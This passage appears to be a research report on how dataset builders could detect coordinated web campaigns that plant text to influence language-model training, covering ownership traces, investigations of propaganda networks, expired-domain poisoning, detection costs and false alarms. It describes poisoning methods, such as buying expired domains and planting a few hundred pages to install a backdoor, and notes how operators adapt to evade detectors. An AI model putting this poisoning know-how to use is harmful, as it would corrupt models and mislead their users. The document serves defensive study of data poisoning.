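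This difference in motive limits how useful the old benchmarks are to a dataset builder. Reviewers labelled sites that tried to deceive search engines, and looked for signs such as hidden text and repeated keywords. They would probably have counted a fluent pump review on an otherwise normal site as a good page. Gyöngyi and colleagues also deliberately included few small sites in their test, partly because reviewers have little to judge on a site with little content. A low-volume campaign would put its pages on small sites of this kind.

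Search spam was also far more common than a campaign would be, making up 8.1% of pages in the first of the two hand-checked samples. If a detector found 90% of its targets and wrongly flagged 5% of everything else, about 61% of the pages it flagged in that sample would be spam. With 150 campaign domains among 33.1 million, only about one in 12,000 flagged domains would belong to the campaign.

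## Evidence from website investigations: ownership, hosting and domain age

Besides hyperlinks, an owned-domain campaign can leave traces outside its text, such as publisher IDs, servers and registration dates. These can connect sites that never link to each other. A crawl archive holds some of these traces.

### What can tie two websites together

| Trace | What a match may mean | In a Common Crawl record? |
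|---|---|---|
| Publisher ID | Same advertising or analytics account | Yes, unless a script adds it later |
| Page template | Same operator, designer or software | Yes |
| Hosting address | Same server or same hosting company | Yes, as it was at the time of the fetch |
| Certificate | Same organisation or same host | No, but public logs list certificates |
| Name servers | Same provider | No, but anyone can look up the current ones |
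| Registration record | Same buyer, or only the same seller or date | No, it takes a separate query for each domain |

Google's advertising service, AdSense, gives each account a publisher ID, which the owner pastes into a page's source to earn money from adverts there. An account has one holder and can't be transferred, so two sites with the same ID normally earn money for the same person or company. Google Analytics codes only show who receives a site's visitor statistics. Someone who copies a page may also copy its code, so a match isn't quite proof.

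The hosting address is the IP address of the machine that answered the crawler. A dataset builder could reconstruct part of a site's hosting history by combining captures from many crawls. Investigators usually get this history from passive DNS data, which are logs of the addresses a domain has pointed to.

A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right site, and one certificate can cover many domains. Name servers translate a domain into an IP address. Most owners probably use the ones that come with their hosting, so shared name servers are weak evidence of common ownership unless few other domains use them. The registration record gives the date and the registrar, the company that sold the domain, and it used to name the buyer.

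### Grouping sites by publisher ID

Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, tested how well such codes group websites. In April 2021 they opened the home pages of 962,000 popular websites in an automated browser, waited for the adverts to load and saved the results. They searched for AdSense codes, two generations of Analytics codes, and codes for Google Tag Manager, a tool for managing scripts. They then grouped the sites in five steps:

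1. They removed strings that only looked like codes, such as "G-BACKPACK".
2. For each service, they drew a graph that connected every website to the codes on it.
3. They merged these graphs into one that connected two websites if they shared a code. Each shared code added 1/*n* to the strength of the connection, where *n* is the number of codes of that kind that occurred on more than one site.
4. They ignored companies that place adverts for thousands of unrelated sites, and kept only the strongest 5% of the remaining connections.
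5. They split what was left into groups with the Girvan–Newman algorithm, which repeatedly cuts the connection that lies on the most shortest paths between sites.

The graph had about 127,000 websites before the fourth step's pruning. The final result had 2,369 groups containing about 11,000 websites, and 61% of the groups were pairs. The researchers visited over 1,280 sites in 112 groups and confirmed that each group had a single legal owner. One group consisted of 45 national sites of the electronics company Philips. Another had more than 140 sites about singers and bands whose record labels all belonged to Warner Music. These checks are good evidence that shared codes can reveal a common owner even when that owner uses several company names, but they don't give an error rate for the other 2,257 groups.

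Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. Only about 10% of the websites had an AdSense code, and almost 88% of AdSense accounts appeared on just one site. A site built to influence a language model doesn't need adverts or visitor statistics, so its operator can leave out the codes for both.

A crawl probably contains most of the codes that exist. The researchers found 99.4% of AdSense codes in the HTML, but their browser had run each page's scripts. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so the share in a crawl will be somewhat lower. Analytics codes have become less useful since the study. In the older format, the first digits identified the account, so two sites matched even if the owner had created a separate code for each. Google retired that format in 2023, and the newer codes contain no account number.

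Many sites that sell advertising space publish an ads.txt file, which lists the accounts that may sell the space and marks each one as the owner's or a reseller's. These labels would help a dataset builder ignore intermediaries, but Papadogiannakis, Markatos and colleagues (2023), in *Who Funds Misinformation?*, found a valid file on only 198 of 1,044 fake news sites. They also grouped 114,500 websites by shared codes and found that owners of fake news sites run entertainment and business sites too, so deleting everything with the same owner would remove some ordinary pages.

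### From six Italian websites to 123 domains

*PAPERWALL* (2024), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes an investigation from the first clue to the operator. The clue came from the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*, which in October 2023 exposed six sites, with names such as romajournal.org, that posed as local news outlets. None was in Italy's official register of news organisations, and all had an unusual amount of news about China.

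Citizen Lab looked up the hosting history of the six domains and found that each had pointed to at least one of three IP addresses. It then searched for every other domain that had pointed to those addresses since April 2018 and listed 74. The published list repeats some domains and counts subdomains separately, so it covers only about 45 registered domains. Each address could have served thousands of domains, but the three together had served fewer than a hundred, so they probably had a single customer.

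The investigators still had to look at the sites. They marked four domains as doubtful because they had used an address before or after the rest of the network did. They also withheld the name of one domain that seemed to belong to a legitimate business. An automatic rule based on addresses would have added that business to the network.

Investigators repeated the search from 18 Korean sites that a South Korean government agency had exposed, and by late December they had found 123 domains. All the sites ran on WordPress, a very popular publishing program, and used the same popular plug-in. The active ones used Tencent's cloud service, which anyone with a phone number and a bank card can rent. Neither the software nor the hosting would have been convincing evidence on its own. The usernames of the people posting articles were more distinctive, and four of them, including "Tina" and "Chunqt",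 seem to account for 110 of the 123 sites. The sites also had nearly identical menus and often published the same article at about the same time.

The last step was to identify the operator. The Korean agency had named Haimai, a public relations firm in Shenzhen, apparently because Haimai advertised paid articles on the sites. Citizen Lab considered this insufficient evidence, since at least three other firms sold articles there. It then found the same AdSense code on the two oldest domains in the network and on Haimai's official website.

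Citizen Lab treats the shared code as proof that the same people set up those two domains and Haimai's site. This is reasonable, but the code directly connects only two of the 123 domains to the firm. The other 121 are linked to it through the servers, usernames and content they share with the rest of the network. The overall case is fairly convincing because the different kinds of evidence are consistent, but someone had to judge at each step whether a match was meaningful.

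A program with access to old crawls could have repeated some of this work, such as matching the AdSense code and the addresses. The starting point would have been harder to automate, because it depended on a journalist noticing odd newspapers and checking a national register. The network also left plenty of material to compare, with about 5,200 pages on one site, whereas a low-volume campaign would have one or two per domain.

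### Other investigations and the value of old captures

VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, used a similar method to map the Pravda network. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) starts from pravda-fr.com and four sister sites with the same server and HTML structure. The agency then found 41 sites with the same browser icon and the string "ZOV" in their source, and another 147 through IP addresses, for a total of 193.

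The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) adds registration times. For example, 30 of the sites were created within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. It also identifies TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, as closely involved in creating and running the network. The evidence includes TigerWeb's logo and its director's email address, which were at the bottom of archived pages but no longer appeared on the live sites. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) later confirmed the connection, also from archived pages. A dataset builder who keeps past crawls may therefore have evidence that an operator has since deleted.

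VIGINUM didn't claim to know who was behind TigerWeb, which could have been working for an unknown client. Ownership evidence often leads to a contractor like this. Not knowing the client matters for public accusations, but it matters less to someone building a dataset, who only needs to know that the sites are not independent.

These investigations all began with content that somebody already found suspicious. Graphika, which studies online influence operations, began its *Glass Onion* investigation with two articles that 41 accounts from a known Chinese operation kept posting. According to the Miami Herald, Graphika eventually identified 43 domains and 37 subdomains that imitated news outlets.

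### False links from shared hosting and site builders

Unrelated websites often have matching records because their owners use the same services. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, examined 1.52 million domains that security programs had flagged between January and May 2026. The two busiest IP addresses each served more than 230,000 of the domains that attackers had apparently registered themselves. Most of the busiest addresses belonged to Cloudflare, which relays traffic between visitors and a site's real server and so hides the server's address. Many honest sites use Cloudflare too. A program that linked every pair of domains on just one of the two busiest addresses would create over 26 billion links.

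Giving common traces less weight only partly solves this. Suppose one address serves 230,000 of the 33.1 million domains in a crawl, and an AdSense code appears on four of them. The TF-IDF factor from the social-media studies, ln(1 + *N*/*n*), is about 5.0 for the address and 15.9 for the code. The address would still get almost a third of the code's weight, although it is practically no evidence of common control. It would be safer to ignore very common traces altogether, as Papadogiannakis and colleagues did with advertising intermediaries.

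According to *Threat Intelligence*, a page by the web security company Report URI, a shared hosting address is meaningful only if it has a single tenant. The registered holder and size of the address block usually reveal whether it does. In RSIS's *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024), researchers in Singapore connected five sites that posed as news outlets. The sites shared an address and a central source of images, and were registered at around the same time, but the report describes part of its evidence as circumstantial.

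Site-building services also create false links between sites through their source code. Google's Blogger puts its own AdSense code on its users' blogs, and Papadogiannakis and colleagues cite a count of more than 364,000 websites with that code. Web designers can create false links too. TigerWeb also put its logo on websites it made for restaurants, sports clubs and transport companies, so grouping sites by that logo would have placed a Crimean restaurant in a propaganda network.

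### Classifying sites by their infrastructure

Some researchers use the same traces to judge websites individually rather than to link them. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained a classifier to sort websites into disinformation, authentic news and everything else without using their articles. They used about 550 examples of each category and 33 features, of which 18 concerned the domain, nine the certificate and six the hosting.

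Disinformation sites tended to use cheap registrars and mass-market hosts, while real news sites tended to have older domains. News companies often used one certificate for many local papers. Some cheap hosts also put many customers on one certificate, so a shared certificate can link unrelated sites.

On the researchers' own dataset, the classifier separated disinformation from the other classes with an AUC of 0.95. They then ran it for five days on 1.3 million websites that had appeared in new registrations, new certificates or social-media posts. Of 100 sites it labelled as disinformation, only five were, including two that nobody had publicly reported. The researchers consider this precision of 0.05 good enough when a person checks every result, but it would be far too low for deleting sites automatically.

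They suggest several reasons for the drop. A third of the sites in the dataset were disinformation, but such sites are rare on the live web. The training examples were also getting old. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise dead websites, because only about 34% of the disinformation sites in the dataset were still online, compared with all of the news sites.

A builder could calculate about a dozen of the 33 features from crawl records alone, including five of the six that the classifier relied on most. These five are whether the domain name contains a news word such as "herald", the length of the name, the WordPress plug-ins, the hosting network and whether the site uses WordPress. The news word is the most important feature, which makes the classifier specific to fake newspapers, since a pump review site wouldn't have such a word in its name. Domain age was less useful.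 The researchers call a domain's lifespan one of their most predictive features, but it ranks 22nd in their own list, just behind the time since registration.

### Three dates for one domain

Domain age can be measured from three dates: the start of the current registration, the last change of owner, or the site's first appearance in a crawl. The last change of owner may be much later than the registration. The first appearance in a crawl shows only that the site existed by then, because crawls can miss a site for years.

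Suppose a gardening club registers a domain in 2009, Common Crawl first captures it in 2012, and the club stops paying for it in 2024. If the registry deletes the domain and a pump seller registers it again that year, the registration date becomes 2024, and the archive contains captures older than the registration. This mismatch is easy to check and is a fairly reliable sign that the domain was used before, though not that the new owner is dishonest.

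If the seller buys the domain before the registry deletes it, for example at a registrar's auction, the registration date stays at 2009. Public records may give no clear sign of a new owner, but the archive still might, because a buyer who wants advertising income has to replace the old publisher ID. Papadogiannakis and colleagues compared quarterly snapshots of over 191,000 websites and found that only 3.35% changed their AdSense codes between one snapshot and the next. If a site's code and subject both change at once, the site probably has a new owner.

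### Detecting abuse at registration

Spammers and fraudsters need many domains because security companies quickly block the ones they use. They often buy domains in bulk and give them similar or random-looking names. *PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that looks for such habits when a domain is registered, before it has done any harm. TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016) reports that the system used 22 features and that the researchers studied 12.8 million .com and .net domains over five months.

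PREDATOR detected 70% of the malicious domains with a false positive rate of 0.35%, typically days or weeks before blocklists did. That is a good result for a system that doesn't examine the website. However, 0.35% of 12.8 million domains is about 45,000 false positives, so a registrar could use the result to decide which buyers to check but shouldn't cancel every flagged domain. PREDATOR learned from domains that criminals used for spam, phishing and malware, and a few hundred review sites with sensible names might not look like those at all.

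Several registries, the organisations that run domain endings such as .nl, now have their own detectors. The DNS Abuse Institute (2023) lists systems in use for .nl, .eu and .uk, and *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of how criminals choose where to register domains, also mentions .be. Some registries still see who bought a domain, which can give them an important advantage over a dataset builder.

### The loss of owner data

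Until 2018, anyone could usually look up the name, email address and phone number of a domain's owner through a service called WHOIS. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect that year, registrars began to hide these details for most domains. Many owners also use privacy services, which list their own details in place of the owner's. *Criminal Abuse of Domain Names*, by the consulting firm Interisle, found that the missing contact details significantly hinder and delay cybercrime investigations.

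In January 2025 a newer protocol, RDAP, officially replaced WHOIS for .com and other generic domain endings. RDAP returns registration records in a standard format that programs can read, so the registrar, dates and name servers are easier to collect. It doesn't reveal hidden owner names.

In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, tested how much they could still learn without owner data. They looked for batches, which are groups of domains that someone registers almost at once. Among domains with the same registrar and name servers, they linked any registered within five seconds of each other. A single batch can therefore span several minutes, as long as each registration comes within five seconds of the one before.

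They applied this to 16.6 million domains from the first three months of 2025, and 42% fell into a batch. They kept only batches of 10 to 1,000 domains whose names were similar to each other or statistically unusual, which left 16%. One registrar compared a sample of batches with its customer accounts and found no mistakes in those with ten or more domains. A batch of this size is thus strong evidence of a common buyer, though the check covered only one registrar. The bulk data is available only inside ICANN, so a dataset builder would have to collect the records another way.

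One buyer may have honest reasons to register many domains. Companies, for example, may register many versions of a brand name. Based on the published counts, about three quarters of the domains in the filtered batches were on none of the blocklists that the researchers checked. DNS Research Federation's *Bulk Registrations Uncovered* therefore recommends presuming that a batch is innocent until there is other evidence against it.

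Batches of domains registered together are more useful once one member is known to be bad. In slides on this kind of clustering from a meeting of RIPE, a forum for network operators, treating every domain in a batch with a blocklisted member as suspect added 179,344 domains, slightly more than were already on the blocklists. A dataset builder who had found one campaign site could search for others in the same way, if the actor had bought the domains together.

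### Why many new domains are honest

About 1.5 million (9%) of the 16.6 million new domains that Cheadle and colleagues studied appeared on a blocklist in the following months, most of them for spam. Blocklists miss some abuse, but even if the true share were three times as high, most new domains would be legitimate, such as those of new shops, festivals and local clubs. Rejecting all domains less than a year old would also remove much of the web's content about recent events.

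Domain age looks more useful when the starting point is domains known to belong to attackers. Mashood and Nabeel found that such domains had a median age of 60 days when security programs first reported them. About 30% were at most a week old, and 90% were younger than 403 days.

These figures leave out flagged domains that were at least three years old, because the researchers assumed they were legitimate sites that had been hacked. If these roughly 159,000 domains were included, about 12% of the domains with a known age would be at least three years old. Some of them may be hacked sites, but others may be domains that an attacker bought or kept in reserve. The figures also describe attacks such as phishing, in which a domain is useful for only a short time. Someone who wants to get content into a training dataset has to wait for the crawler and may have no reason to use a new domain quickly.

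### Expired domains

An actor who doesn't want to wait for a domain to age can buy an old one. *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, calls this advantage "residual trust", because people and programs continue to rely on a domain without noticing that its owner has changed.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines expired domains in image datasets that consist of a list of web addresses with captions. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images again from those addresses. If a domain on the list has expired, someone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address, and every later copy of the dataset will include the new picture.

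"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" looked up all the domains in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% in COYO-700M. By buying the domains with the most images per dollar, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset for about $60 a year, or roughly 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. To test whether so few images could affect a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

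They also bought six expired domains per dataset and recorded who requested the missing files, without serving any harmful images. They counted over 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

This attack doesn't work on pages already in Common Crawl, because the archive stores the pages themselves and a later buyer of the domain can't change them. But the buyer's new pages can enter future crawls, and a filter that gave old domains a better score would make buying them more attractive.

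Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched two datasets for domains where both the images and the owner had changed, and found only a domain speculator who returned an advert for every image request. They used purchase dates in WHOIS records to detect changes of owner, so they might have missed domains that changed hands without a new registration.

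### Using the traces together

A few traces are strong enough to connect two sites almost on their own. The strongest is a publisher ID that appears on only a handful of domains and doesn't belong to an intermediary. A batch of ten or more similar names, registered within seconds of each other, is nearly as strong. Rare details in the source code, such as the "ZOV" string, are also strong evidence if the builder has checked that they don't come from a commercial template. An IP address with few tenants is somewhat weaker evidence, because the tenants change over time.

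Domain age, cheap registrars, popular plug-ins and large hosting companies can only help investigators decide which sites to examine first. Many of these signals together aren't necessarily strong evidence, because they tend to occur together. A small business that buys the cheapest package from a popular host gets a new domain, a shared IP address, a shared certificate and a standard template in one purchase.

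Common control doesn't prove that sites are part of a campaign, as the 45 Philips sites show. Evidence of common control is most useful for explaining a suspicious group of texts. If 40 apparently independent sites make the same odd claim about a pump maker's competitor, they might all have copied one press release. If 30 of them also share an advertising account that appears nowhere else, those 30 aren't independent, and a builder has a good reason to count them as one source. This evidence doesn't depend on the pages' wording, so it can separate groups that text clustering can't. But a builder can't conclude that sites are independent just because they have no traces in common.

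These traces don't help against third-party injection, because they all describe the victim's site. If two victims' sites share an owner, the match could lead an investigator to a publisher who did nothing wrong. An investigator may be able to tell from the source code which comment software a page uses, and so how easily a stranger could post there, but not who wrote the comment.

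## Measured costs and false alarms at the scale of a web crawl

A dataset builder who uses these methods has to pay for computing and for outside data such as registration records, and has to accept some harm from wrong flags. Recent measurements suggest that anyone who can afford to train a large model can afford the computing. Wrong flags are probably the bigger problem, and nobody seems to have measured them on a crawl.

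### Avoiding most of the comparisons

Two billion pages form about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and measurements in *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) give an idea of how long so many comparisons would take. *SEDD* describes a program that finds near-duplicates on GPUs. The program uses MinHash with 16 bands and compares only pages that share a bucket in at least one band. On C4, a public dataset of 365 million pages, its settings work out to about 76,000 comparisons per page instead of 365 million.

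Those comparisons took 19 minutes on 32 GPUs, and the whole job took 26 minutes. At the same speed, comparing every pair among two billion pages would take this cluster about five years. Using buckets would probably cut that to five or six hours.

In a test on a million news articles, the program using the shortcut found 97% of the 289,229 duplicates found by comparing every pair. But it accepts only pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8, and loosening its settings to catch reworded texts would slow it down.

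Some faster methods discard information that a search for campaigns needs. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text from prompts, the program LSHBloom runs twelve times faster because it replaces the usual index with Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact table that records only whether a value has occurred before, so LSHBloom can delete a copy but can't identify the other domains that carry the same text.

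For embeddings, builders can use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which sorts the embeddings into clusters and compares each page only with pages in its own cluster or a few nearby ones. *CuraWeb* used about 49,000 clusters for one of its later steps. If two billion pages were split evenly among that many clusters, searching within each cluster would take about 4 × 10¹³ comparisons in total, 49,000 times fewer than comparing all pairs. The search can miss similar pages on opposite sides of a cluster boundary.

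A builder can also compare domains instead of pages. Fifty million domains form about 1,600 times fewer pairs than two billion pages. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly datasets of 45 to 51 million domains built from Common Crawl, with links and up to six sample pages for each domain. Building one month's link graph took about 120 hours on 16 processor cores. Extracting the text took a day and a half, and computing one embedding per domain took about two days on 12 GPUs.

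However, these summaries would miss many low-volume campaigns. If a domain has 65 pages and two are planted, a random sample of six has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The pipeline also drops domains with fewer than three links, so a new review site with one incoming link and one link to the pump shop would be missing from the data.

### What embeddings cost

*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) measured the speed of 26 embedding models on an H100, a common data-centre GPU that rented for $2.49 an hour. It also scored these models and ten large language models on 37 tasks, such as clustering and search. The table applies the paper's figures to two billion pages, assuming 1,000 tokens per page.

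| Model | Score | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 Small | 63.1 | 130 | $320 |
| Jina v5 Nano | 73.9 | 1,700 | $4,200 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 4B | 75.9 | 12,100 | $30,000 |
| Octen 8B | 77.2 | 19,000 | $47,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (a language model) | 77.6 | – | over $4 million |

The last figure covers the price of reading the pages but not of generating the model's answers and reasoning. In these tests, reasoning alone made up 28% to 81% of the cost of the models that used it. The best embedding model did as well as Gemini on clustering, so there is little reason to pay for a language model at this stage.

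Real jobs may run more slowly than these benchmarks. *DS@GT at LongEval* (2025) reports 21 hours on one older GPU for about two million web documents. At that rate, two billion would take about 21,000 GPU-hours. Splitting pages into passages to find planted comments wouldn't add much to the compute needed for embedding, because the number of tokens stays about the same, but it would produce many more embeddings to compare.

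CleanBase's miss rate depended heavily on the embedding model, so a dataset builder would also need to test an embedding model that uses less compute on planted text before relying on it.

*Luxical* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, computes embeddings without a GPU. It counts common five-token sequences in a page and passes the counts through a small neural network. A quality filter built on it processed 23.1 MiB of text per second, compared with 1.6 MiB for a filter that used a larger model on a GPU. DatologyAI also tested it by cutting 50,000 web pages in half and searching for each half's partner. Luxical was much worse than larger models at ranking the partner first, but came close to them at placing it somewhere in a longer list, so it may suit a rough first selection. But its vocabulary contains only the two million most frequent sequences in a sample of web text, so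 it would probably ignore an unusual phrase that could identify a campaign.

### Checking a list and searching without one

To check a crawl against a list of known domains, a program looks up each page's domain once and doesn't need to compare pages with each other. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains in 1,482 CPU-hours. At that rate, two billion pages would take about 100 CPU-hours.

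Brandizzi describes the 306 domains as part of the Pravda network, but the results don't fit the network's history. The search found 3,783 documents from 2013, about 880,000 from 2020 and nearly two million from 2024. DFRLab says the network began in 2014, and its audit of Common Crawl found that the English-language site had been growing only since 2023. Over two thirds of Brandizzi's matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak.

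This is probably because the search also matched ordinary newspapers. Brandizzi began with every address containing "pravda", then assembled the list using domains from DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future. The word means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and *Ukrainska Pravda*, a leading Ukrainian news site, and the Slovak daily *Pravda* have it in their addresses but don't belong to the network. In a footnote, Brandizzi estimates that only about 2.68% of the matching documents were "hardcore propaganda". Searching for the word also misses real members of the network, such as crimea-news.com, which DFRLab identifies as the network's first version.

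This would also help explain why matches in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from Nvidia, were 15 times as common in the high-quality part as in the low-quality part (30 per million documents against 2). If many of the matches are real journalism, a filter that works well would produce this result. Brandizzi finds it alarming and takes it as a sign that filters have trouble with subtle propaganda.

Open-ended discovery takes more computing than checking a list of known domains, perhaps 170 GPU-hours to group near-duplicates and hundreds or thousands more for embeddings. A large developer can still afford this. More importantly, discovery produces groups of pages that nobody has judged yet, whereas someone has already investigated the domains on a good list.

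### Data from outside the crawl

Registration records require a separate query for each domain, and registries limit how fast one user can send queries. At one query per second, querying all 33.1 million domains in a monthly crawl would take 383 days. If other evidence had narrowed the search to 115,000 domains, it would take 32 hours. The records are therefore more useful late in a search, when few candidates remain.

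Expert ratings are even scarcer. Kondrup and colleagues used one of the largest collections, which combines six sources and covers 11,520 domains, about one for every 2,900 in the crawl. They also tested whether GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, could rate domains from their names. It was right 52.8% of the time, no better than giving every domain the same answer, and gave no answer for up to 40% of domains. With web search, its accuracy rose only to 54.4%. A low-volume campaign would probably use small, obscure sites, which are the hardest to find outside information about.

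### 38 million innocent pages

If a builder ran CleanBase, the similarity detector by Jin and colleagues, on two billion pages that included 250 planted ones, it would wrongly flag about 38 million pages at its average false positive rate of 1.9%. At the 5.7% miss rate from one of the harder attacks, it would find about 236 of the planted pages, so only one flagged page in 161,000 would be planted. These figures are only illustrative, because CleanBase's largest published test had 5.4 million documents.

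The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 8.5 million for half of the flagged pages to be planted. To be 95% confident that a detector met that rate, a builder would have to run it on about 25 million pages known not to be planted, without a single false alarm. Nobody has a collection of that size in which people have checked every page.

Raising the similarity threshold would reduce false alarms, but perhaps not by enough. When the CuraWeb team had GPT-4o judge pairs of pages, GPT-4o rated 37.5% of the pairs with an embedding similarity of 0.99 or more as not redundant, compared with 85% of those between 0.90 and 0.92. Many pages also match because they use the same template. The team found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of such pages, including tax calculators that differed only in the place and the rate.

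Classifying domains instead of pages still produces many false alarms. The best classifier in *CrediBench* sorted domains into credible and not credible with 85% accuracy. If its error rate were the same for both kinds, it would reject nearly seven million credible domains in a month's data. It was also trained on few examples of persuasion, because about 98% of its labelled examples came from phishing datasets.

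### Who loses when flags are wrong

Deleting 38 million pages would remove only 1.9% of the crawl, and developers routinely delete far more. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes accepting some false positives when removing duplicates to keep the process fast. Deleting similar pages can also help a model. *CuraWeb* removed another 19% of its documents by comparing embeddings after ordinary duplicate removal, and its test models performed better as a result.

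However, the published shares imply that this step removed about 37% of documents on science, technology and mathematics, but only 13% of the rest. Technical pages share a lot of vocabulary, so their embeddings are similar even when their content differs. Some of the deleted pages were real duplicates, and a later step favoured technical pages, but a campaign detector based on the same kind of similarity would probably affect the same subjects most.

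Simple rules can also remove useful pages. The CuraWeb team estimated that a standard set of quality rules would keep 12.7 billion of its 39.1 billion documents. The rules kept 34.2 billion after the team adjusted the thresholds to protect material such as formulas and code. One of the original rules removed a lot of mathematics because it rejected pages with too few alphabetic characters.

No published audit seems to measure how often a coordination detector would wrongly flag small-language sites, local newspapers or new publishers. There is indirect evidence that all three are at risk:

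- *Small-language sites.* A builder who deleted every match in Brandizzi's search would probably lose a leading news site in Ukrainian and another in Slovak. Smaller languages have fewer independent sites to replace such a loss, and deleting honest pages also increases the influence of what remains. State media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in one audit. If a detector wrongly removed a fifth of the other pages, that share would rise to 21.3%.
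- *Local newspapers.* Many print the same agency reports. The *Olmo 3* pipeline already removes pages copied across domains that differ only in their headers or footers, so local papers lose some articles even without a campaign detector. They would lose much more if a flag applied to the whole domain, because their own reporting would go too.
- *New publishers.* Kondrup and colleagues found that 19% to 28% of the domains in a month's data had not been there the month before. Not all of these were newly registered, but a rule against unfamiliar domains would affect a large part of the web. Common Crawl's preference for well-linked domains already puts new sites at a disadvantage.

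### Responses other than deletion

The simplest alternative is to keep one page from each suspicious group, as duplicate removal does. This would reduce a campaign of 250 similar pages to one, and would keep one copy of a news agency report that ran in 40 newspapers. But it works badly when the pages only look alike, because each may contain something the others don't.

A builder can also give flagged pages less weight, so that each has a smaller chance of entering the training data. *Merlin* mentions SoftDedup, which already does this for duplicates. A weight of 0.4 would leave about 100 of 250 planted pages, and 100 pages failed to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A subject flagged by mistake would keep 40% of its flagged pages. However, an actor who planted 625 pages would still get 250 through, and nobody has tested whether lower weights protect a model from persuasion.

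*CuraWeb* uses two gentler methods that a builder could adapt. The first adds two to eight points to a page's score for each embedding match, depending on how similar the pages are, and deletes the page only if the total exceeds ten, so one match alone is never enough. This lowered the share of wrong decisions from 37.5% to 28.0% for the most similar pages and from 85.0% to 44.4% for the least similar. The second gives pages in very dense clusters a lower diversity score when the pipeline chooses the final training data, so it is less likely to select them. The team designed both methods to improve data quality and didn't test them on planted text.

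A builder can also cap the number of pages from each suspected operator. With a cap of 50, correctly linking all the campaign's domains would leave 50 of its 250 pages. Linking domains that hold only half of the pages would leave 175, which is between the number that failed and the number that worked. An innocent newspaper chain with 10,000 pages would lose almost all of them, so a builder should cap only the pages in a suspicious group, not everything the operator publishes.

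People could review groups before any of this happens, but they couldn't review 38 million pages' worth. At ten pages per group, there would be 3.8 million groups, and spending one minute on each would take about 32 years of full-time work. A language model could first read five pages from each group, which would cost about $38,000 at Gemini 3.1 Pro's price, plus the cost of its answers. Nobody seems to have tested on a crawl whether a model can tell a campaign from ordinary repetition.

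A smaller model could do some of this reading with less compute. Three changes made labelling about 50 times as fast in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset with labels for billions of documents. Switching to a small model made it 3.6 times as fast, shortening the answers multiplied the speed by another 10, and training the model to work without instructions multiplied it by another 1.4. But the small model would also copy any mistakes in the labels it learned from.

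### A staged search

These compute requirements suggest that a search for campaigns could start with the methods that need the least compute and use heavier ones only on the documents that remain. Developers already build datasets this way. Reflection first removes exact copies, then uses MinHash to find likely near-duplicates, and then counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one page into the other. *CuraWeb* started with 184.9 billion documents and compared embeddings for only 8.0 billion of them.

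| Stage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Check every domain against investigated lists | Tested on billions of pages, but only as accurate as the list |
| Group near-duplicates and count the domains in each group before deleting copies | Grouping tested on more than a trillion tokens; using the count to find campaigns is a proposal |
| Select pages on likely target subjects with a cheap model | Tested for general search and quality filtering, not for campaigns |
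| Compare passages using better embeddings and keep groups that span many domains | Tested on news sites and on collections of up to 5.4 million documents, not on a crawl |
| Look for shared links, publisher IDs and registration dates | Each tested separately, mostly on known or suspicious sites |
| Review the remaining groups, then reduce their weight or cap their pages | Weighting tested for data quality; use against campaigns is a proposal |

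Limiting the search to one subject before running CleanBase would greatly improve precision. Suppose 200,000 pages in the crawl discuss pumps, including all 250 planted ones. At the same error rates as before, CleanBase would wrongly flag about 3,800 pages and find 236 planted ones, so about 6% of the flagged pages would belong to the campaign. One person could read all the flagged pages in a few weeks. Computing the embeddings would cost about $5, even with the most accurate embedding model in the table. But the builder would have to think of checking pumps first, and repeating the search for thousands of subjects would bring back many of the false alarms.

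Each further stage reduces false alarms only if it uses different evidence from the earlier stages. If a check on publisher IDs wrongly matched one innocent page in a hundred, independently of the text, the 3,800 false alarms would fall to 38. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because sites that share a template or an owner tend to match on several checks at once.

Every stage also loses part of the campaign. If three stages each kept 80% of the planted pages, only 128 of 250 would remain. A strict early stage can also discard pages that a later stage would have caught. Two versions of a review that each have one word in ten replaced at random still agree on about 81% of their words, so Reflection's final comparison could easily recognise them as related, but a typical MinHash stage would not pass them on. A builder who reuses a duplicate-removal pipeline would therefore need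 to loosen its early stages, and handle the extra work this creates, before the later stages could help.

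## How campaigns change to avoid detection

Most of the detection rates so far come from campaigns whose operators didn't know about the detector. Operators who do know can change whatever the detector measures, so each stage of a search may miss more of their campaign than it did in tests. But these changes can also make a campaign less effective or more expensive, and people who build detectors count on this.

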